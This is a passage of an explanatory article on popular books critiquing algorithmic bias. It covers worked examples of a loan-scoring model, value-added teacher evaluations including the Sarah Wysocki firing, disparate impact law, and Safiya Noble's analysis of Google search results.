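# Popular critiques of algorithmic bias by O'Neil, Noble, Benjamin and Broussard, and the debate they started

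## The four books and how automated decisions work

Algorithmic bias is the usual name for unfair treatment of people by automated systems that rank, score or sort them. Banks, courts, employers, police forces and search companies all run such systems. In this debate, "algorithm" can mean anything from a short list of rules to a large statistical model. Researchers were writing about the problem by 1996, and it reached general readers about two decades later, when four American authors each published a book arguing that these systems harm people while appearing neutral.

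Cathy O'Neil holds a Harvard doctorate in mathematics and taught at Barnard College before joining the hedge fund D.E. Shaw in 2007, just ahead of the credit crisis, according to Penguin Random House's *Cathy O'Neil*. Amstat News' *Cathy O'Neil* (2023) describes her later work at a risk-analysis firm and, from 2011, as a data scientist in online advertising. It also covers her involvement in the Occupy Wall Street protests and her growing alarm at the use of mathematics to intimidate and then exploit people. Her book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, published in the fall of 2016, is about scoring models, the software that helps decide who gets into college, who gets a job and what drivers pay for insurance.

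Safiya Noble has a master's degree and a doctorate in library and information science, according to UCLA's *Safiya U. Noble*. Librarians have long argued about how catalogs classify people, and she extended that argument to Google in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), her book about commercial search engines. The harm she describes is different in kind from most of the harms O'Neil describes, because a search engine does not refuse anyone a loan.

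Ruha Benjamin, a Princeton professor, has a doctorate in sociology from Berkeley and wrote her first book about stem cell research (Princeton University, 2018). *Race After Technology* (2019) covers the widest range of subjects of the four books. Longworth's review lists predictive policing, beauty contests judged by software, genetic testing, résumé screening and the test cards Kodak used to calibrate color film. Meredith Broussard is a journalist who can program. She has been a features editor at the *Philadelphia Inquirer* and held software jobs at AT&T Bell Labs and the MIT Media Lab, according to NYU Journalism's *Meredith Broussard*. Her *Artificial Unintelligence* (MIT Press, 2018) is about technology that people adopt because they believe a computer must do the job better, such as self-driving cars and software for schools.

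### How a scoring model is made

O'Neil's cases, and many of Benjamin's, involve a model that gives each person a score. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) describes building such a model as a loop. People measure the world, fit a model to the measurements and act on its predictions, and their actions change the world they measure next.

A lender building a model to assess loan applicants starts with a table of past borrowers. Each person has a row, with columns for details such as income and savings, and a last column for what became of the loan. The builders then choose a target, the outcome that the model should predict. The lender wants to know whether an applicant is creditworthy, but nobody can look that up. Barocas and colleagues point out that creditworthiness is an idea that grew out of the business of extending credit, not a property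 that people simply have or lack. So the builders use a proxy, a quantity they can measure in place of the one that matters, such as whether a borrower fell three months behind on payments. Other models use arrests as a proxy for crime, or managers' reviews as a proxy for being a good employee.

Software then searches the table for the patterns that best predict the proxy from the other columns. The result is the model, which estimates a new applicant's risk from their details. Finally, someone picks a threshold, and the lender turns down everyone whose estimated risk is above it.

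The proxy a model is trained to predict deserves more suspicion than any other column in the table, because a flaw in it always distorts the predictions, while flaws in other columns may not. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests will overstate that group's share of crime. Checking the model against arrest records will not reveal the mistake, because the records contain it too. Some targets are much more reliable, such as whether a defendant appeared in court, which is recorded directly. Even then, a missed date can mean that the defendant fled or that they could not get out of a work shift.

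Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a person flagged as a likely defaulter who would have repaid, and a false negative is a person who passes and then defaults. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. False positives mostly harm applicants, while false negatives mostly harm the lender, which sets the threshold.

### A hundred loan applicants

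A model with no information about race can still reject applicants of one race more often. Suppose 50 white and 50 Black people apply for loans, and the lender's model considers only whether an applicant has savings worth three months' income. In both groups, 10 percent of past borrowers with such savings defaulted, compared with 40 percent of those without. The lender rejects anyone with a default risk above 25 percent, which means everyone without the savings. After decades of lower pay and redlining (banks' practice of limiting credit in particular neighborhoods, which harmed Black residents), 40 of the white applicants have the savings but only 20 of the Black applicants do, so the lender rejects 10 white applicants and 30 Black applicants.

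| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (savings) | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Rejected (no savings) | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| False positives, among those who would repay | 6 of 42 | 18 of 36 |
| False negatives, among those who would default | 4 of 8 | 2 of 14 |

The lender rejects 20 percent of the white applicants and 60 percent of the Black ones. The disparity in the third row is arguably worse. The lender rejects one in seven of the white applicants who would have repaid the loan, and half of the Black applicants who would have. It also mistakenly approves half of the white applicants who will default, but only one in seven of the Black applicants who will.

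Leaving race out did not help, because savings carried much of the same information. Tschantz (2022) notes in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that this remedy, called blindness, is unpopular with researchers because a machine-learning system (one that finds its own rules in examples) can in effect reconstruct the missing attribute from other data. The lender cannot just delete the savings column either, because savings predict repayment, and without that column every applicant would get the same estimated risk, 22 percent. A real lender has hundreds of columns, so deleting one would harm the predictions less, but it would also remove less of the information about race, because address or employer would still carry it.

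The score is at least calibrated, meaning that 40 percent of applicants given a 40 percent risk default, whichever group they belong to. But the two groups here have different overall default rates, 16 and 28 percent, and Barocas and colleagues warn that a calibrated model will then make errors at different rates for each group. This difference doesn't mean the lender miscalculated. The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, involves the same conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

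The lender could set a separate threshold for each group. To approve 80 percent of Black applicants as well, it would have to lend to 20 more people without savings. Twelve of them would repay and eight would default, and the false positive rate among Black applicants would fall from one in two to one in six. The lender would also treat two people with identical savings differently because of their race. Barocas and colleagues call this method crude and add that no mathematical principle determines where the thresholds should go.

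The lender also never learns that 24 of the 40 people it rejected would have repaid, because someone who gets no loan leaves no repayment record. Next year's table will therefore include only people whom this year's model approved. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's output changes the data that the model later learns from or that people use to judge it.

In a real case, Amazon used a data-driven system to choose which neighborhoods would get free same-day delivery. A 2016 investigation, which Barocas and colleagues describe, found that in many US cities Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in one of these neighborhoods. Amazon replied that it had chosen them based on cost and efficiency, and that race was not an explicit factor. That may well be true, and it is also true of the invented bank above.

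### Four meanings of "bias"

Much of the quarrel over these systems comes from people using the word "bias" to mean different things. To a statistician, bias is an error that does not average out, such as delivery estimates that always come out a few hours too early. By that standard the loan model is unbiased, because it predicts 22 defaults in the whole pool and the lender would get 22. Somebody who cares about unequal error rates would call the same model badly biased, because its error rates are one in seven and one in two. A third person, concerned with unequal outcomes, would point to the approval rates of 80 and 40 percent. All three are right about the same hundred people because each means something different by bias, so Barocas and colleagues mostly avoid the word.

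The statistician's verdict also depends on accurate records. The bank's old staff might have quietly given late white borrowers an extension but recorded late Black borrowers as defaulters. A model fitted to those records would match them perfectly but wrongly rate Black borrowers as riskier than white borrowers who had paid just as late.

The remaining meaning, demeaning portrayal, does not appear in the loan example. Barocas and colleagues used translation software to translate English sentences about people in various occupations into Turkish and back. Turkish pronouns have no gender, so the software had to choose one when translating back into English, and it chose by stereotype. Across dozens of occupations, two things almost perfectly predicted the pronoun: the share of women in the job, and the habit in written English of using "he" when the sex is unknown. The portrayal was demeaning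 even though nobody lost a job because of it. The result dates from before 2022 and describes the translation systems of the time.

Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, gave the two kinds of harm the names that most writers now use. An allocative harm occurs when a system denies people a good such as a job, a loan or their liberty. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays people in a way that demeans their group. Allocative harms are easier to count, and computer scientists have given them more attention. But representational harms often contribute to allocative ones and can also do damage in their own right, according to *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on testing language models. An employer who has absorbed a stereotype may act on it later, though it would be very hard to trace a particular rejection to a particular page of search results.

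### Disparate impact

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which is an unjustified burden on a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, regardless of intent. The disparate impact doctrine comes from a Supreme Court case about an employer that introduced aptitude tests for promotion on the day the ban on job discrimination took effect, as Barocas and colleagues recount in their chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*. Congress added the doctrine to the employment statute in 1991.

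A claim goes through three steps. The plaintiff shows that the rule selects one group much less often than another. The employer may then offer a business justification. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would have served the employer's purpose with less discrimination. In hiring, federal guidelines treat a gap of more than 20 percent between selection rates as possible grounds for a lawsuit. The loan model approves Black applicants at half the white rate, so it would easily fail that test, but failing it would only start the case. The lender would correctly answer that savings predict repayment, and the two sides would then argue over whether something else, perhaps a record of rent paid on time, predicts it as well with a smaller gap.

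The doctrine's adequacy was in doubt before any of the four books appeared. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), Barocas and Selbst argued that data mining can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers, and can also "discover" useful regularities that are really old patterns of exclusion. O'Neil read the paper that October and concluded, in a mathbabe post also titled *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), that existing law was not equipped for this kind of unintentional discrimination.

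The law on lending has since become weaker. In April 2025 a presidential order told federal agencies to drop disparate impact, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it from its lending rules effective July 21, 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), thought it unclear whether courts would accept the bureau's reading of the statute. In October, two groups sued over the change, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). A lender using the model above therefore faces less risk from federal regulators than it did when the books came out.

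### Where the authors agree and where they part

All four authors hold that a model embodies human choices about what to count, what to predict and whose mistakes to tolerate, and that calling the result neutral shields those choices from challenge. O'Neil does not object to the subjectivity itself. In *Weapons of math destruction*, his review of her book, Kissler reports that she thinks models are bound to be subjective and that the most damaging ones often come from hiding it. The authors differ on who gets hurt and why. O'Neil writes chiefly about class and how models make lucky people luckier and unlucky people unluckier, while Benjamin focuses on race and Noble on race and gender together. Broussard's typical case is a machine that does not do what its promoters promised, whereas Noble's is a search engine that does what an advertising business wants. Benjamin likewise treats offensive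 incidents as symptoms of something deeper than a glitch. The authors therefore want different things done. O'Neil ends her book hopeful about repair, and in the year it came out she founded a company to audit algorithms. Noble wants public regulation of the search companies, and Broussard wants people to stop giving computers jobs that computers do badly. Benjamin offers "abolitionist tools" in her subtitle, which sounds like refusal, but Longworth notes that she also suggests audits and stops short of any general recommendation.

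## O'Neil on secret scoring models that people cannot contest

In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O'Neil uses the title phrase for scoring models that are opaque, damaging and large in scale. The people scored by such a model cannot see how it works, it damages their lives, and it could spread to millions of others.

She applies the test loosely and admits that some of her classifications are open to quibbles. Some prisoners can see the scores that predict whether they will reoffend, but she counts those scores as opaque because nobody shows the prisoners how their answers produced them. A couple of her other examples weren't large when she wrote, but she includes them because they could grow. She also accepts that the same models get some people into Harvard and find others cheap loans. She answers that too many people suffer, but she doesn't try to add up the gains and losses, an issue several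 of her critics take up.

O'Neil's example of a healthy model is baseball statistics. Teams study where each batter tends to hit the ball and move their fielders accordingly. Anyone can look up the numbers, which mostly record actual hits and strikes rather than proxies. With a dozen or so new games a day, analysts can see where their predictions went wrong. The players and analysts also both want to win. O'Neil doesn't object to simple models such as a smoke alarm, which relies on a single variable and usually works.

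Every model contains somebody's definition of success. In her TED talk, transcribed in Naked Capitalism's *Data Scientist Cathy O'Neil* (2017), O'Neil says she counts a family dinner as a success if her children eat vegetables, while her youngest son would count it as one if he got to eat Nutella. She then imagines hiring software for Fox News, whose founder had recently lost his job after more than 20 women complained of sexual harassment. A builder might train the software on 21 years of applications and define a good hire as someone who stayed four years and won a promotion. The software would filter out women, because women there had rarely met that definition. Each of the builder's choices sounds reasonable, which is why O'Neil thinks outsiders need to see them.

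### Admissions, hiring, insurance and welfare

The earliest of her cases dates from around 1980, when St George's Hospital Medical School in London began to automate the first stage of its admissions. O'Neil explains in *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms* that the results were sexist and xenophobic because the school had trained the program on past decisions with the same biases. "Trained" is slightly misleading, since a member of staff wrote the rules himself to match what the human selectors did. The rules matched the selectors' decisions closely, including their habit of marking down women and people with foreign-looking names. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality concluded in 1988 that the school had discriminated.

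Kyle Behm had taken time off from college for mental health treatment before he applied for a part-time job at a large supermarket chain, according to 99% Invisible's *The Age of the Algorithm*. He took a personality test and didn't get an interview. He would not have learned that the test had ruled him out if a friend had not worked there. His father, a lawyer, prepared claims against seven companies, arguing that the test amounted to a medical examination, which disability law forbids before a job offer. The supermarket, like the lender in the loan example, had no way of finding out whether it had turned away a good worker.

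O'Neil's insurance example is weaker. *Consumer Reports* analyzed some two billion price quotes and found that car insurers gave credit history more weight than driving history. According to *Scientific American*'s review of the book, Florida drivers with clean records and poor credit paid on average $1,552 more than drivers with excellent credit and a drunk-driving conviction. O'Neil thinks insurers do this mainly because poor customers are less likely to notice or to shop around. The reviewer for *The American Prospect* (2017) objected that she never considers whether credit history predicts accidents better than past driving does. Credit history does at least predict claims, as the Federal Trade Commission concluded in 2007. A driver with a clean record may still reasonably think it unfair to pay more because of a statistical association, but O'Neil accused the insurers of something closer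 to a swindle.

College rankings also don't fit her definition well. The *U.S. News* formula was at least partly public, and Baylor University used what it knew to raise its ranking by paying for students it had already admitted to retake the SAT. The damage came from scale, because hundreds of colleges were trying to match one magazine's idea of a good college. A more open formula would have made that easier.

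Australia's automated welfare debts fit O'Neil's critique best. From 2016 the government compared what people on benefits had reported earning with their annual tax records. Benefits depended on income in each two-week period, but the tax records gave only a yearly total, so the software divided the total by 26. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits, the software would count A$1,000 of income for every two weeks of unemployment and calculate a debt. People had to find old payslips to disprove a debt. O'Neil argued in 2017 that the welfare department had designed the system to save money and had given little attention to false positives.

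The later findings were worse than her account. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal." Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income this way would require a change in the law. The government had abandoned the scheme by the time of the report, after raising more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

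Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out in a reply to O'Neil that every concrete harm in her essay came from a public body. He blamed bad government purchasing and thought private firms had stronger reasons to get their models right. But the essay doesn't mention Behm or the Florida drivers, who dealt with private companies and whom competition did not help much.

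### How a value-added score works

O'Neil (2016) opens *Weapons of Math Destruction* with a model for scoring schoolteachers, the case she has returned to most often. Many American districts wanted to know which teachers were good. Ranking them by their pupils' test results would have rewarded whoever taught the richest children, and leaving the judgment to principals invited favoritism. O'Neil agrees that both of these older methods were unfair. Value-added modeling was supposed to fix this by measuring how much pupils improved.

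The software uses each pupil's score from last year, and usually other details such as poverty or a learning disability, to predict this year's score based on how similar pupils did. It then subtracts the prediction from the pupil's actual score, so a child predicted to get 500 who gets 510 counts as plus 10. The teacher's raw value-added score is the average of these differences across the class. Some districts then average several years together, or pull scores from small classes toward zero.

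A class can beat its predicted scores for reasons unrelated to the teacher. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013) treats the difference between each pupil's actual and predicted scores as the sum of the teacher's effect, anything that affected the whole class (such as flu in test week) and factors specific to that child. Averaging over 25 children reduces the effect of these individual factors but does not eliminate it.

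Some invented numbers show how much error is left. Suppose that pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, so about two-thirds of pupils score within 100 points of the average. Chetty and colleagues estimate that a teacher one standard deviation above the average, meaning better than about five in six colleagues, raises scores by 14 points in math and 10 in English on this scale. Now suppose that a pupil typically scores 60 points above or below the prediction for personal reasons. Averaging over 25 pupils divides that error by five, the square root of 25, which leaves 12 points. Events that affect the whole class might add another error of 8 points. The squares of independent errors add, so the total error is about 14 points rather than 20.

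In math, luck affects a single year's scores about as much as real differences between teachers do. Teaching accounts for 14² / (14² + 14.4²), or 49 percent, of the variation in scores.

| | Typical error in a teacher's score | Share due to teaching, math | Share due to teaching, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class of 25 | 14 points | 49% | 32% |
| Four yearly classes of 25 | 7 points | 79% | 66% |

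Suppose a district fired the 5 percent of teachers with the lowest math scores after one year. If luck and teaching quality both follow a bell curve, about two in five of those fired would truly be among the worst 5 percent of teachers. Nearly all of the others would be below average but not among the worst 5 percent, and about 3 percent of those fired, or six in 200, would be better than the average teacher.

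Pulling the scores toward zero doesn't help much here. Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* that if every class has the same number of pupils, this adjustment shrinks every score by the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged. To show how large the noise is, they also applied ordinary value-added models to the heights of New York City pupils, which teachers cannot affect. The models estimated that a teacher one standard deviation above the average made fourth graders 0.65 inches taller. On a common scale, the "effect" on height was 0.22, compared with 0.29 for math and 0.26 for English.

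### Sarah Wysocki

Michelle Rhee, the chancellor of Washington's public schools, introduced a teacher evaluation system called IMPACT in 2009. Mathematica Policy Research, a consulting firm, built the system's value-added model. The value-added score, for teachers who had one, initially made up half of the evaluation. Classroom observations and other measures made up the rest. In the summer of 2011 the district fired 206 teachers whose total scores were too low.

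One of them was Sarah Wysocki, who was in her second year of teaching fifth grade at MacFarland Middle School. Her principal and her pupils' parents thought highly of her, and one evaluator called her one of the best teachers they had ever met, but her value-added score was so low that it outweighed their praise.

Wysocki suspected that her pupils' earlier test scores had been inflated. Many of them came from Barnard Elementary School, where 29 percent had scored at an advanced level in reading, five times the district average. Yet some struggled to read simple sentences when they reached her class. Journalists later found unusually high numbers of erased and corrected answers on tests at 41 Washington schools, including Barnard. Teachers there had a motive to cheat, since they could earn bonuses of up to $8,000 for good results and lose their jobs for bad ones. *When Value-Added Scores Don't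 Make Sense* (Loewus, 2012) reports that more than half of Wysocki's class had come from a school under investigation.

If she was right, her problem differed from the luck of a small class because a larger class would not fix it. In the invented class of 25, if 13 pupils arrived with last year's scores inflated by 30 points, that could raise the class's predicted average by as much as 16 points and lower the teacher's score by the same amount. That is more than the gap between an average math teacher and one ranked about a sixth of the way up from the bottom.

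Wysocki appealed and lost. Jason Kamras, the official who had created IMPACT, told the *Washington Post* that the erasures were "suggestive" but not conclusive, and that the district had treated her fairly. O'Neil observes that the district held Wysocki to a much higher standard of evidence than it had ever applied to the model. Wysocki found a new job within days at a school in a wealthy Virginia district that didn't fire teachers over test scores.

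O'Neil tells the rest of the story less carefully. She writes that the scoring system tagged Wysocki and 205 others as failures, but the value-added model probably played no part in most of those firings, because only teachers of certain grades and subjects had value-added scores. Loewus put them at 12 percent of the district's teachers, and a Mathematica employee who had worked on the model put them at about 20 percent. A proportional share of the 206 would be about 25 to 41 people.

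The same employee made two other objections in a reply to the book. O'Neil says the district had no feedback showing when the model was wrong, but classroom observers were rating the same teachers, and a persistent conflict between the two measures would have been obvious. She also calls the model "a fiercely guarded corporate secret," although Mathematica had published five technical reports on it and offered the public very similar program code.

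Mathematica makes the stronger case about whether the method was secret, though teachers at the time had reason to feel shut out. Sarah Bax, a Washington math teacher, spent months asking Kamras how the scores worked, and he eventually told her to wait for a technical report. Mathematica's point about feedback is less convincing. In Wysocki's case the two measures conflicted badly, and Kamras said that such a gap was "quite rare" and didn't necessarily mean that anything had gone wrong. The observations didn't help her, though they could show the district whether the model worked overall.

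*D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores* (Ujifusa, 2014) reports the district's admission that errors by Mathematica gave 44 teachers the wrong rating for 2012–13, half of them too low and half too high. The district had fired one of the 44 and was trying to reinstate that teacher. About 440 teachers had value-added scores that year, so about one in ten had the wrong rating.

### Are the scores nearly random?

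O'Neil has often described value-added scores as almost a random number generator. Her evidence comes from New York, where the *New York Post* obtained thousands of teachers' scores through a freedom of information request and published them. Gary Rubinstein, a math teacher, noticed that some names appeared more than once, and in *Analyzing Released NYC Value-Added Data Part 2* (2012) he showed that the same teacher could rate as highly effective and highly ineffective in the same year. O'Neil cites 665 teachers who had two scores, for example because they taught both seventh- and eighth-grade math. She reports that the two scores were more than 40 points apart on a 100-point scale for one in four of these teachers.

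The New York scores were more consistent than random numbers would be, though not by as much as anyone would want from a score that might get somebody fired. Two unrelated numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, are more than 40 points apart 36 percent of the time.

Year-to-year comparisons also suggest that the scores aren't pure chance. If they were, the correlation between a teacher's results in consecutive years would be about zero, and if they were perfectly stable, it would be one. Bitler and colleagues report that studies have found correlations from 0.18 to 0.64. The invented class above would produce 0.49 in math and 0.32 in English, well within that range. They also cite research from Florida in which lasting differences between teachers accounted for between a fifth and a half of the variation in a single year's scores. Even the height study doesn't support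 O'Neil's phrase. When Bitler and colleagues followed teachers over several years, the effects on height almost vanished, while the effects on test scores did not.

The best evidence against O'Neil comes from Chetty and colleagues, who studied more than 2.5 million pupils in a large city and linked most of their records to their parents' tax returns. They asked whether high-scoring teachers raise scores or simply get easier pupils. In 2010 the economist Jesse Rothstein had shown that a pupil's *future* teacher appeared to affect this year's results. Since that is impossible, his finding suggests that schools sort pupils in ways the models miss.

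Chetty and colleagues looked at what happened when teachers moved. Suppose a fourth-grade teacher with a high score leaves a school. If her score came from easy pupils, the next group of fourth graders should do about as well without her. Instead, test scores fell by almost exactly as much as the value-added estimates predicted. The discrepancy was 2.6 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the upper end of the margin of error was 9.1 percent. *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates* repeats the test with seven years of data from Los Angeles, with a similar result. Random numbers could not have predicted these changes, or Chetty and colleagues' finding, in a companion paper, that pupils of high-scoring teachers were more likely to attend college and earned more as adults.

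Washington may still have been wrong to fire Wysocki. Chetty and colleagues showed that the predictions are right on average, but they can still be far off for individual teachers. Their study combined several years of results, while many districts, including Washington, used only one. They also warned that the scores could become less reliable once jobs and bonuses depended on them, which is what happened to Wysocki if she was right about the erasures. O'Neil wrote in *Alien Algorithms* that the numbers might be useful for a whole school or district, which is a better version of her argument than the one about random numbers.

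The alternatives to value-added scores are noisy too. Bitler and colleagues note that other researchers think the scores, though unstable, predict a teacher's later performance better than the other available measures do. So a district that replaced the scores with principals' opinions might make more mistakes, though a teacher could ask the principal for an explanation.

### The Houston ruling

The corporate secrecy that O'Neil wrongly attributed to Washington existed in Houston. The Houston school district bought its teachers' scores from SAS, a software company that treated its method as a trade secret, and used the scores in decisions to dismiss teachers. The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge ruled differently on different parts of their complaint, and that division bears directly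 on O'Neil's argument.

The teachers lost their challenge to the scores' accuracy because the judge held that the Constitution lets a government use a blunt tool that may produce only marginal results. But they won the right to a trial over the secrecy of the scoring. Because SAS kept its code secret, no teacher could recalculate a score to check for errors, and the judge thought that a jury could find this a violation of due process, the right to a fair procedure before the government takes away somebody's job. The two sides settled that autumn, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

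### Did pupils gain?

Will Rinehart's 2018 review for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes technology regulation, makes a different complaint, that O'Neil blames the model for what was a political bargain. Washington's mayor had taken control of the schools from the elected board and appointed Rhee. She offered the teachers' union raises of 20 percent, plus bonuses of $20,000 to $30,000 for effective teachers, in return for more freedom to fire weak ones. The federal government was also giving out $3.4 billion in grants that favored such evaluations. The union's president accepted that value-added scores were relevant but thought that half of the evaluation was too much. In Rinehart's account, people chose how much weight to give the model's scores and where to set the threshold.

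Rinehart also accuses O'Neil of forgetting the pupils. He writes that Wysocki may have been a false positive, but that the old system had kept many poor teachers in their jobs. He argues that the central question should be whether children learned more after the system changed.

His first point is correct, but O'Neil could accept most of it. She says in the book that models reflect the goals of the people who commission them, and she notes that the district's reward was political. The bargain explains why officials wanted a number, but not why they stood by one they had good reason to doubt. His second point is harder for her to answer, because the book says almost nothing about whether Washington's schools improved.

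A 2013 study by Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff compared teachers whose IMPACT ratings fell just below a cutoff, where a second low rating would mean dismissal, with teachers just above it. The two groups were nearly identical in quality, so any later difference was probably due to the threat of dismissal. Teachers just below the cutoff were 11 percentage points more likely to leave voluntarily, and those who stayed improved their ratings. Education Week (2013) reported an objection from the union's new president, Elizabeth Davis, that the study measured improvement in IMPACT scores, while pupils' overall achievement had been flat.

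A later study by Adnot, Dee, Katz and Wyckoff, *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS* (2017), looked at pupils' results directly. When a low-rated teacher left a Washington school, math scores in the affected grades rose by about 0.21 standard deviations, or 21 points on the scale used above. This large gain suggests that most of the teachers IMPACT pushed out were weak. The invented district would lead us to expect this, since nearly all of its dismissed teachers were below average.

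Washington was an exception. By the 2015–16 school year, 36 of the 46 states with new evaluation systems were using value-added scores or similar measures of pupils' progress, according to Bitler and colleagues. In *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, Bleiberg and colleagues (2021) used differences in when states introduced these systems to estimate their effect on pupils. They found no effect on average, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out a gain as small as 0.015 standard deviations in test scores. They suggest, as one explanation, that most places made teaching less secure without raising pay to compensate, whereas Washington also raised pay.

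In answer to Rinehart, pupils gained in Washington but apparently not in the country as a whole. O'Neil's critics can fairly say that her leading example of a destructive program was a successful one. But the national result weakens their case, because it means that most states imposed noisy scores on their teachers without measurable benefit.

### O'Neil's argument in 2026

O'Neil restated her thesis in July 2026, in an interview for SuperDataScience Podcast's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*. When the host asked whether more powerful AI called for a sequel, she replied that she was frightened by algorithms' secrecy, the lack of anyone responsible for checking them or answering for their mistakes, and people's lack of choice about using them. Complexity had never been the reason, she said, and such a system could be as simple as a flow chart. The scores that judges use to predict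 reoffending, which she still considers the most terrifying, are sometimes just questionnaires with the points added up.

This differs a little from the definition in the book, because it replaces scale with lack of choice. The new version fits O'Neil's own cases better. Australia's debt scheme harmed people on benefits using simple division, and they had no alternative to it. Most American drivers have to buy insurance. The new definition also holds up against Mathematica's strongest objection, since publishing a method does not oblige anyone to investigate the score of a teacher like Wysocki. O'Neil has not given up the weaker claim, and told the host again that districts had fired teachers on the basis of "almost a random number generator."

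O'Neil said that the systems in her book were "still awful" and that nobody had dealt with them. Her newer examples include chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves. She had considered writing a sequel, but a book takes her about four years and would be out of date by the time it appeared, so she started a podcast instead.

She also described a division she first noticed at the TED conference in 2017. The teachers and truck drivers she had interviewed for the book felt that algorithms were happening to them, while the TED audience was sure that the technology was happening for them. She thinks some of that audience may be starting to feel as the teachers and drivers did, now that employers such as Meta are planning to record their own engineers' keystrokes.

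## Noble on search results that demean Black women and girls

Noble takes most of her evidence in *Algorithms of Oppression* from search results, whereas O'Neil wrote about scores. Before becoming a professor, Noble spent twelve years in marketing and advertising, selling to Black and Latino customers. Her complaint is partly from a marketer's perspective, that companies were bidding for the words that describe Black girls while the girls had no say. She calls this algorithmic oppression, meaning racism and sexism that commercial information systems reproduce when they work normally, and she denies that such results are glitches.

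### What Google returned for "black girls"

In 2009 a friend told Noble to Google "black girls" and see what happened. Noble got pornography and assumed it was a passing fault. In *A Society, Searching*, the first chapter of her book, Noble (2018) describes trying the search again when her stepdaughter and some young cousins were visiting and she wanted to find them something to do. Google returned another page of pornography while the girls were a few feet away, so she closed the laptop and looked for other entertainment.

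Her best evidence is a screenshot of the first page of results on September 18, 2011. She had not typed "porn" or "sex," but a porn site came first, more followed, and explicit ads ran down the side of the page. Noble wrote in The Root's *Google Equates Black Girls With Sex; Why?* that only one result in ten was for an organization that tries to empower Black girls. Another was for a rock band of white British men who called themselves Black Girls. President Obama's daughters did not appear. In an excerpt from the book in Time, she counts the words on the page: a vulgar name for female genitals four times, "sugary" twice, and "teen" once.

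Noble also collected autosuggestions, the endings that Google offers while someone is still typing. In January 2013 she tried "why are black women so." The book's cover lists endings to that question, including "angry," "loud" and "lazy," but also "attractive" and "confident." Google draws such suggestions largely from what other people have typed. A United Nations campaign that year placed sexist suggestions over photographs of women's mouths to show how widespread sexism was. Noble thought the campaign put too little blame on Google, since the company chose to display the suggestions.

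Her other examples come from Google Images. She searched for "professor style" while logged in to her own account, and complains that the pictures did not allow for professors who looked like her. In June 2016 Kabir Ali, a Black teenager in Virginia, posted a video in which a search for "three black teenagers" brought up mug shots, while a search for "three white teenagers" brought up wholesome, smiling groups. The video spread within two days.

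The image searches are weaker evidence than the 2011 page. Noble prints results for "ugly" from January 2013 beside results for "beautiful" from December 2014, and Google could have changed a lot in the 23 months between them. Ali's comparison is better because he changed one word and searched again immediately.

### How a page gets to the top

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, modeled their ranking method, PageRank, on academic citations. A link counts as a vote for the page it points to, and a vote from a page with many votes counts for more. In a simplified version, every page starts with one point and passes on 85 percent of its score, divided equally among the pages it links to.

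Suppose a charity for Black girls has one incoming link, from a school's page that links to three sites. The school's page has a score of 1 and passes on 0.85, split equally among the three sites, so the charity's score rises from 1 to 1.28. A porn company owns five small sites that each link only to its main site. Together they pass on 4.25 points, which raises the main site's score from 1 to 5.25. That is about four times the charity's score, although nobody outside the company has linked to the main site.

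Google tries to detect networks like this one, and it weighs many other signals. But the search engine optimization industry is paid to arrange links and wording so that clients' pages rise, and pranksters have done the same. In the mid-2000s, so many people linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography that it became the top result for the phrase.

Another weakness of links, which Noble traces back to citations, is that counting them does not show whether the writer approved of the source. According to Colorlines' *The Surprising Reason Why All Google Searches Aren't Created Equal*, the neo-Nazi group Stormfront for years ran a site under Martin Luther King's name that spread misinformation from near the top of Google's results. A teacher who linked to the site to warn pupils about it would normally have raised its ranking.

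Google can also use data on which results people click and which they skip to rank pages for later users. People mostly click near the top of the page, so a site that gets there collects more of the clicks that keep it there, in a feedback loop like the lender's.

Officially, advertising works separately from ordinary search results. Advertisers choose keywords, say how much they are willing to spend, and pay when somebody clicks. Noble wrote in The Root that Google used one algorithm for ads and another for ordinary results. In the book she also claims that advertising influences the ordinary results, which Google has long denied, but she doesn't demonstrate it in her chapter. She does have good evidence of the temptation to favor advertisers, because Brin and Page predicted in the paper that introduced Google that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards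 the advertisers."

Pornography could have dominated the search results for "black girls" even without the advertising system. Porn sites sort women by race and use the phrase constantly, while a school or a magazine for Black girls may hardly use it. LaToya Shambo, who runs a marketing firm called Black Girl Digital, told the technology news site The Markup that porn companies had probably done the best job of producing material for Google to associate with those words. Sites for white girls in a mostly white country rarely need to mention race. So a ranking method with no information about race can still treat the two groups differently, as the loan model did.

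### Dylann Roof's search

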